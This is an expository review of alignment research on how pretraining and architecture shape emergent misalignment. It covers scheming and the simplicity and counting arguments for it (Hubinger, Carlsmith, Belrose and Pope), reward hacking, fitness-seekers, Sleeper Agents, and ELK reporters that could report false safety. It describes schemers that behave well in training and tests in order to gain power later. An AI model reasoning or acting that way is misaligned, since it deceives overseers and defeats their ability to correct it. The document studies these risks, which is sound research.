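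Suppose a model is fine-tuned on answers that give a person's birthplace, diet and favourite composer. Each fact fits thousands of people, but the combination may fit only one. A model that learned about this person in pretraining can fit every training answer by imitating them, and may then imitate them on other subjects. A randomly initialized network has not learned about this person, so training on the same facts could not lead it to the same broad behaviour.

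### Experiments that change the earlier training

Researchers can test the influence of pretraining more directly by changing the pretraining text and keeping the architecture fixed. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these differences but didn't eliminate them.

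In this experiment, text about AI directly described the behaviour that the researchers later measured. The experiment shows that pretraining can give a model a preference that survives later training, but not how the model would choose between two goals that fit the same fine-tuning data.

Askin and colleagues came closer to testing that choice. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on artificial tasks that each had two acceptable answers. They called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was harmful. In one task, the input was a sequence of steps, and the aligned answer was the last step while the misaligned answer was the first. After training the network to give aligned answers everywhere, they trained it to give misaligned ones on a single task in a single subject and measured how far the change spread.

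When the task was hard for the network, the change spread further with more misaligned answers in the pretraining data. The pretraining mix had little effect when the task was easy. The change also spread further on tasks that the network had learned well beforehand. All these comparisons used the same architecture, so it can't explain the differences.

Pretraining can also have effects that only appear later. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models pretrained on text meant to instil a desired persona. At the end of pretraining, one scored 52.1 percent on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3 percent for an ordinary model. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the models appeared only after further training that linked the persona to the assistant. Testing only the pretrained model could therefore have missed a difference that later affected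 what it learned.

The form of the training text may matter as well as its content. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found significant differences between models trained on documents about compassion for animals and models trained on question-and-answer examples on the same theme.

Even a short intermediate training stage can change how broadly a model generalizes. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model to misbehave in conversations that began with a description of a character, such as a playful mentor, and measured how far the misbehaviour stayed confined to that character. The gap was 18.5 points for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

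In another run, the researchers first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train the model to respond as the playful mentor in the same way as it normally would. Reward hacking was then no longer confined to the mentor, and the gap fell to −0.1 points. The gap shrank in all nine conditions they tried. The architecture and the fine-tuning data for the bad behaviour were the same with and without the extra stage, so the earlier training determined how far the behaviour spread.

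### Model or dataset

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation in misalignment comes from the model and how much from the fine-tuning data. They trained models on various datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, became significantly more common. The dataset explained 33 percent of the variance, the model 19 percent and the kind of misbehaviour 8 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from particular pairings of model and dataset and from measurement noise.

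This favours the dataset over the model, but the effect of data looks large partly because some datasets were harmless controls and others targeted a specific kind of misbehaviour. The models differed in size, pretraining and instruction tuning as well as architecture, so architecture alone can explain at most part of the 19 percent, though it may also contribute to the effect of the pairings.

The effect of a model's family is harder to estimate. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets with the same procedure and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5.

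| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | December 2025 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 0.001 |

The average score is 0.145 for the three Qwen models and 0.172 for the three Gemma models, a difference of less than 0.03, while scores within the Qwen family range from 0.001 to 0.236. Whether a model is a Qwen or a Gemma therefore does little to predict how easily it becomes misaligned. Ministral and Llama scored higher, but the table includes only one model from each, so the cause could be the family or that particular model. Scores had no clear relationship with model size.

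Ministral's high score may be partly due to damage to its abilities, since it also lost almost seven points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they couldn't measure the effect of the random seed.

Models with the same misalignment rate can also differ in what they have learned. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models therefore do not all reach the same "general misalignment" solution, and two that count as equally misaligned may generalize differently.

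### Why agreement between models proves little

Emergent misalignment has appeared in models from many developers, but this is weak evidence that architecture has little to do with it, because almost all of these models are transformers trained on much of the same web text. The similar results could come from a bias towards the general solution that transformers of every size share, or from stories and arguments that all of the models absorbed in pretraining.

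*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated among more accurate models, models from the same developer and models with the same base architecture.

The last result doesn't clearly show that architecture causes the shared errors, because models built on the same base often share training data or even pretrained weights. More accurate models may make the same mistakes because they have learned the same misconceptions from the web, or because the same questions are hard for similar networks.

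*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that activation directions taken from Gemma and Qwen models could suppress misalignment in other model families, while directions from Llama transferred poorly. The families evidently have something in common internally, but all of them are transformers trained on large amounts of human text, so the similarity could come from the architecture, the data, or both.

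State-space models could help separate the explanations, because they process text differently from transformers. Mukherjee and colleagues included one, Falcon Mamba, among their five models, and its results fell on roughly the same lines as the transformers' results, so a shared transformer architecture can't be the whole reason for the pattern. The exception was OLMo-3-7B, a transformer, which had a slope of 0.16 for the spread of unsafe behaviour from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

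This result favours shared data as the explanation, but one state-space model is not much evidence, and the two designs may share some biases. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) found that Mamba's internal representations matched those of transformers less closely than transformers matched one another, though still far better than chance. The shared lines also describe how behaviour in one subject relates to behaviour in another, but the models differed considerably in how often they misbehaved.

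Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in Domingues and colleagues' tests, possibly because 48 of its 64 layers use a state-space design in place of ordinary attention. But its resistance may instead come from the training method. The researchers trained it by adding small adjustable matrices to certain parts of the network, which didn't include the parts of those 48 layers that pass information between words. The model is also newer than the other Qwen models and had different training before the experiment.

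To separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, researchers would have to pretrain both a transformer and a state-space model on each of two collections of text, then fine-tune all four models on the same ambiguous data, with several seeds for each. Pretraining would be the better explanation if the learned behaviour varied with the text in both architectures, and architecture would be if the behaviour varied with the architecture for both collections. A small version of this experiment could use the artificial tasks that Askin and colleagues designed, because the experimenter already controls everything the network learns from.

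## Arguments from simplicity about scheming

In the experiments described so far, researchers could tell two goals apart by creating a situation where the goals led to different behaviour. That might not work with a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power to pursue another goal later. Such a model would also behave well in any test it recognized, so its answers could match those of an honest model throughout training. In that case, only inductive bias could favour one model over the other.

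The best-known argument that this bias favours schemers comes from AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). The argument relies on simplicity, so its conclusion may depend on how simplicity is measured.

### A short goal and a long one

Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Under this assumption, the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall would fail, because the developers would have moved the coin during training.

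Three kinds of model could still succeed, and Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible. The first contains the intended goal itself, like Jesus, who wants the same things as God. The second contains a pointer to that goal, such as "whatever this person asks for", like Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out what that is. The third has an unrelated goal that gives it a reason to comply, like Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but obeys for fear of hell.

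Hubinger treats each of the three models as a combination of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. All three need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals differ in length. The Jesus model's goal has to spell out everything the developers want. The Luther model's goal only has to point to what they want, but a short pointer can pick out the wrong thing, as when a duckling that follows the first thing it sees ends up following the person who raised it. The Pascal model, which is the schemer, can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips. As developers ask for more complicated things, the first two goals get longer and the schemer's does not, so a strong enough preference for simplicity would eventually favour the schemer.

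The schemer also needs information about what the developers want, but Hubinger argues that this adds nothing to its weights, because it can infer how to behave from its world model each time it receives an input. This inference takes extra computation, so a preference for models that compute little would count against scheming.

Hubinger doubts that such a preference will prevail, because models that generalize well seem to need a lot of computation. The evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representations, which changes both the number of weights and the amount of computation, so it is also evidence that having few weights is not the kind of simplicity that helps networks generalize.

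Architecture matters here because a network with few layers might be unable to do the extra reasoning that scheming requires. This limit is looser for models that write out intermediate steps, as many current models do.

Hubinger doesn't know how large the schemer's advantage is. If it is 10 bits, a modest change to training might overcome it, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

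### Different meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of simplicity in this argument. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program that would result from rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language, and Carlsmith is unwilling to assume that all such measures reflect one objective property.

Another measure of simplicity is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing a programming language, and training plausibly favours algorithms that use fewer weights, because the weights left free can do something else that earns reward. Carlsmith sets aside the "trivial simplicity" discussed earlier, in which "simple" just means "probable".

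Hubinger assumes that a schemer and an honest model differ in length only because their goals do. This assumption is weaker if simplicity is measured by counting weights. A schemer has to work out why behaving well serves its goal and when to stop. In a well-organised program, the general planning procedure could do this reasoning with no extra code. But a real network may plan with many special-purpose parts, and the schemer's reasoning might then need weights that an honest model doesn't.

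Carlsmith also estimates an upper limit on how many weights a simpler goal could save. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1 percent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, then honesty takes at most about a million weights. But a schemer needs the concept too, because it has to appear honest. The comparison should therefore count only the extra weights needed to turn a concept the model has already learned into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once a model understands both, pursuing wabi-sabi need not take more weights.

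Suppose the model stores its concepts in a numbered list and its goal is one of the numbers. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion, 50 bits are enough to label each one. If each bit takes one weight and the honest model's goal has a label of average length, even a schemer whose goal needed no label would save at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

### What fifty weights are worth

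Fifty weights are one twenty-billionth of the network, and Carlsmith concludes that the schemer's advantage may be very small. But a small share of the weights can greatly change the odds that training produces a schemer, depending on how training responds to description length.

If every extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The size of the network is irrelevant, because everything the two models share cancels out. Watanabe's free-energy formula could give an even larger factor. If each of the 50 weights matters separately, they raise the learning coefficient by 25, and after a million training examples the odds are about 10¹⁵⁰ to 1. (Redundant weights would make the difference smaller.)

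The result is very different if training favours short goals only because they leave spare weights that can be used to improve performance. Suppose that making a network 1 percent larger reduces its error by 0.1 percent. Fifty spare weights in a trillion would then reduce the error by about five parts in a trillion, which is far too little to matter given the randomness of training.

Even under the halving rule, the schemer's advantage is easy to reverse. If its extra reasoning takes 60 weights and its simpler goal saves 50, the honest model is favoured by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. Nobody has measured either quantity. Measuring simplicity by program length instead doesn't settle which model is simpler, because description lengths in two reasonable programming languages can differ by hundreds of bits.

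The limit of 50 also assumes that the honest goal is a single entry in the list. A goal such as "follow instructions honestly without causing harm" might need several labels and a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

Carlsmith also notes that if there were a strong preference for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith doubts this would happen, and the agents described earlier partly support that doubt, since their unintended goals involved corners, walls and keys from their training environments. One could reply that things that matter in training become simpler for the network to pursue, but the intended goal would then become simpler too, since it also matters in training.

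A very strong preference for simplicity could even remove the motive for scheming. A schemer plays along partly to keep training from changing its goal. If training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway, playing along doesn't protect it.

### Whether counting proves too much

Hubinger also gives a counting version of the argument, in which only one goal exactly matches what the developers want, but an enormous number of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme. Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize.

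Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that get the 992 training problems right, almost none get even half of the others right, yet trained networks do generalize. Networks can also represent the functions that generalize badly. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples, they got networks that were nearly perfect in training and no better than chance on new data. These networks' weights were usually close to those that ordinary training finds.

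Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. The results depend on how the outcomes are divided up. Treating every orientation of a die as equally likely, for example, implies that it should often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

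In the discussion that followed, Carlsmith defended a looser form of counting. Suppose that Bob ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. If we learn that he played golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, that tells us little about what he eats. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize is evidence against scheming only if the bias that makes them generalize also disfavours schemers. The obvious candidate is a bias towards simplicity, which might favour schemers instead. This is a fair reply to the parody, but it only gives a reason to consider scheming and doesn't estimate how probable it is.

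Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Under Solomonoff's prior, a general rule that takes 20 bits gets a 2⁻²⁰ share of the probability. If memorizing takes 40 bits of instructions followed by a table of answers, all the possible tables together get a 2⁻⁴⁰ share. The general rule is then about a million times as probable as all the tables combined, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize.

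For goals, the same method can favour schemers even if each scheming goal is longer than the honest one. Suppose the honest goal takes 30 bits and each scheming goal takes 50, of which 10 set up some long-term goal and 40 specify which one. There are then 2⁴⁰ scheming goals with a combined share of 2⁻¹⁰, while the honest goal has a share of 2⁻³⁰, so scheming is favoured by about a million to one. This requires the part that all scheming goals have in common to be shorter than the honest goal, which Hubinger assumes but does not prove.

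The result also depends on how quickly probability falls with length. If each extra bit divides the probability by four instead of two, the honest goal has a weight of 4⁻³⁰, or 2⁻⁶⁰. Each scheming goal has a weight of 4⁻⁵⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so all 2⁴⁰ of them together also have a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰. The odds are then even, and any steeper penalty makes the honest goal more likely. In the small networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled, extra layers strengthened the bias towards simple functions. An architecture could therefore change the result without changing the length of any goal, but nobody has measured how steeply probability falls with a goal's length in a large model.

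Belrose objected that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and that real networks don't resemble Solomonoff's prior. Hubinger replied that the mathematics helps avoid mistakes in counting, and that one should choose a universal machine whose prior generalizes about as well as machine learning. But this requirement doesn't determine how the machine ranks goals that fit the same data, as the rigged machine V showed.

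Whether scheming is simple also depends on whether one measures the goal or the behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. By that measure, scheming is complex. Carlsmith points out that a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the change, so scheming may still be simple if one measures only the goal. The sampling experiments measured functions, so they are more direct evidence for a bias towards simple behaviour than for one towards simple goals, but they used tiny networks.

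Hubinger cited evidence that training doesn't always remove a hidden switch in behaviour. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger's team trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them further training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. Another participant in the discussion objected that the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately. The experiment therefore bears on whether scheming would survive training, but hardly on whether it would arise.

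Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks contain a separate goal with a measurable length. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the program might tell the staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would be exploiting the classifier's mistakes, not scheming to prevent lawsuits. Carlsmith replies that people do act on explicit goals, such as buying a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that AI systems might become goal-directed in the same sense. If they don't, comparing the lengths of their goals makes little sense.

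### What training selects

Both sides assume that the rival models do equally well in training, but a schemer may earn more reward than an honest model if the reward is flawed. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, therefore separate the effects of selection and prior preferences. A motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. When several motivations do equally well, the outcome depends on the prior, as in Bayes' rule.

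Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a grader model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code loses reward. Three other kinds of agent could get the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants to be selected so that it can pursue a long-term goal later. The third kind has a mix of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and getting a good score from the grader in another, which together produce the behaviour that earns the most reward.

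Different prior preferences rank these three differently:

| What the prior favours | Result |
|---|---|
| Few weights spent on representing motives | Fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks |
| Motives that come in many versions | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Little computation | Patchworks over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers |
| No parts that training never uses | Fitness-seekers over schemers |

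The last row applies if a schemer never gets a chance to act on its long-term goal during training. The parts that would make it stop seeking reward are then useless, and removing them leaves a fitness-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer may have an equally simple goal, but it also has to work out why getting reward would help achieve that goal. Counting this reasoning as well as the goal can therefore change which kind of misaligned model looks simplest.

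Training doesn't always finish selecting for the motives that earn the most reward. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably miss ways of cheating that would earn more reward, because they never tried them in training. Such models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, and an intended motive can survive even if another would earn more.

Tests before release can also change which motives succeed. Developers might credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer might refuse in order to be released. The test could therefore favor schemers over reward-seekers without making the schemers' goals simpler. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that this model leaves out how AI systems might change their own motives through reflection, which could matter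 most.

### Reporting the truth or predicting a person's belief

The choice of measure also matters when developers want truthful answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Developers train an added part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the cases that people understand.

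One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the AI's knowledge into answers. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, and this ambiguity underlies Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. If a thief replaces the camera's picture with a perfect fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

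According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the simulator reasons its way to answers much as a person would, and this may be much simpler than finding the right way to extract them from the AI's predictor. The simulator doesn't have to want to please anyone to reason this way.

Carlsmith's list of concepts suggests the opposite, that pointing to the truth should be simple, because the list already contains the human concept. Christiano and colleagues instead consider an AI that has no entry for "where the diamond is" and records what is at each point in space. The translator has to search those points and convert the result into a human description. The conversion is easy in this example, but a translator needs one for every concept people ask about, and the conversions could get longer as the AI's internal model becomes more complicated. The simulator needs only the human way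 of reasoning, which stays the same length.

A preference for less computation might favour the translator, since it can use conclusions the AI has already reached, while the simulator has to reason again from the video. But if the AI's internal model is large enough, translating could take more computation than imitating a person.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors. The simulator would work with almost any predictor because it needs only the predicted video, while a translator fits just one. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking for the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. If the predictor is easy to describe, this check adds little to the reporter's length.

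The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses smoothness instead. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. The simulator's answer changes abruptly once the screen moves too fast to appear on the video, while the translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next. A penalty for abrupt changes would favour the translator. But if the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" reverses the meaning with only a small internal change, so the same penalty could favour the simulator.

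A designer could also attach the reporter to an earlier layer, where the AI may have computed what happened to the diamond but not yet what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where this fails too. A thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At that point the AI can predict that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it, so using the earlier layer favours the reporter that predicts the person's belief.
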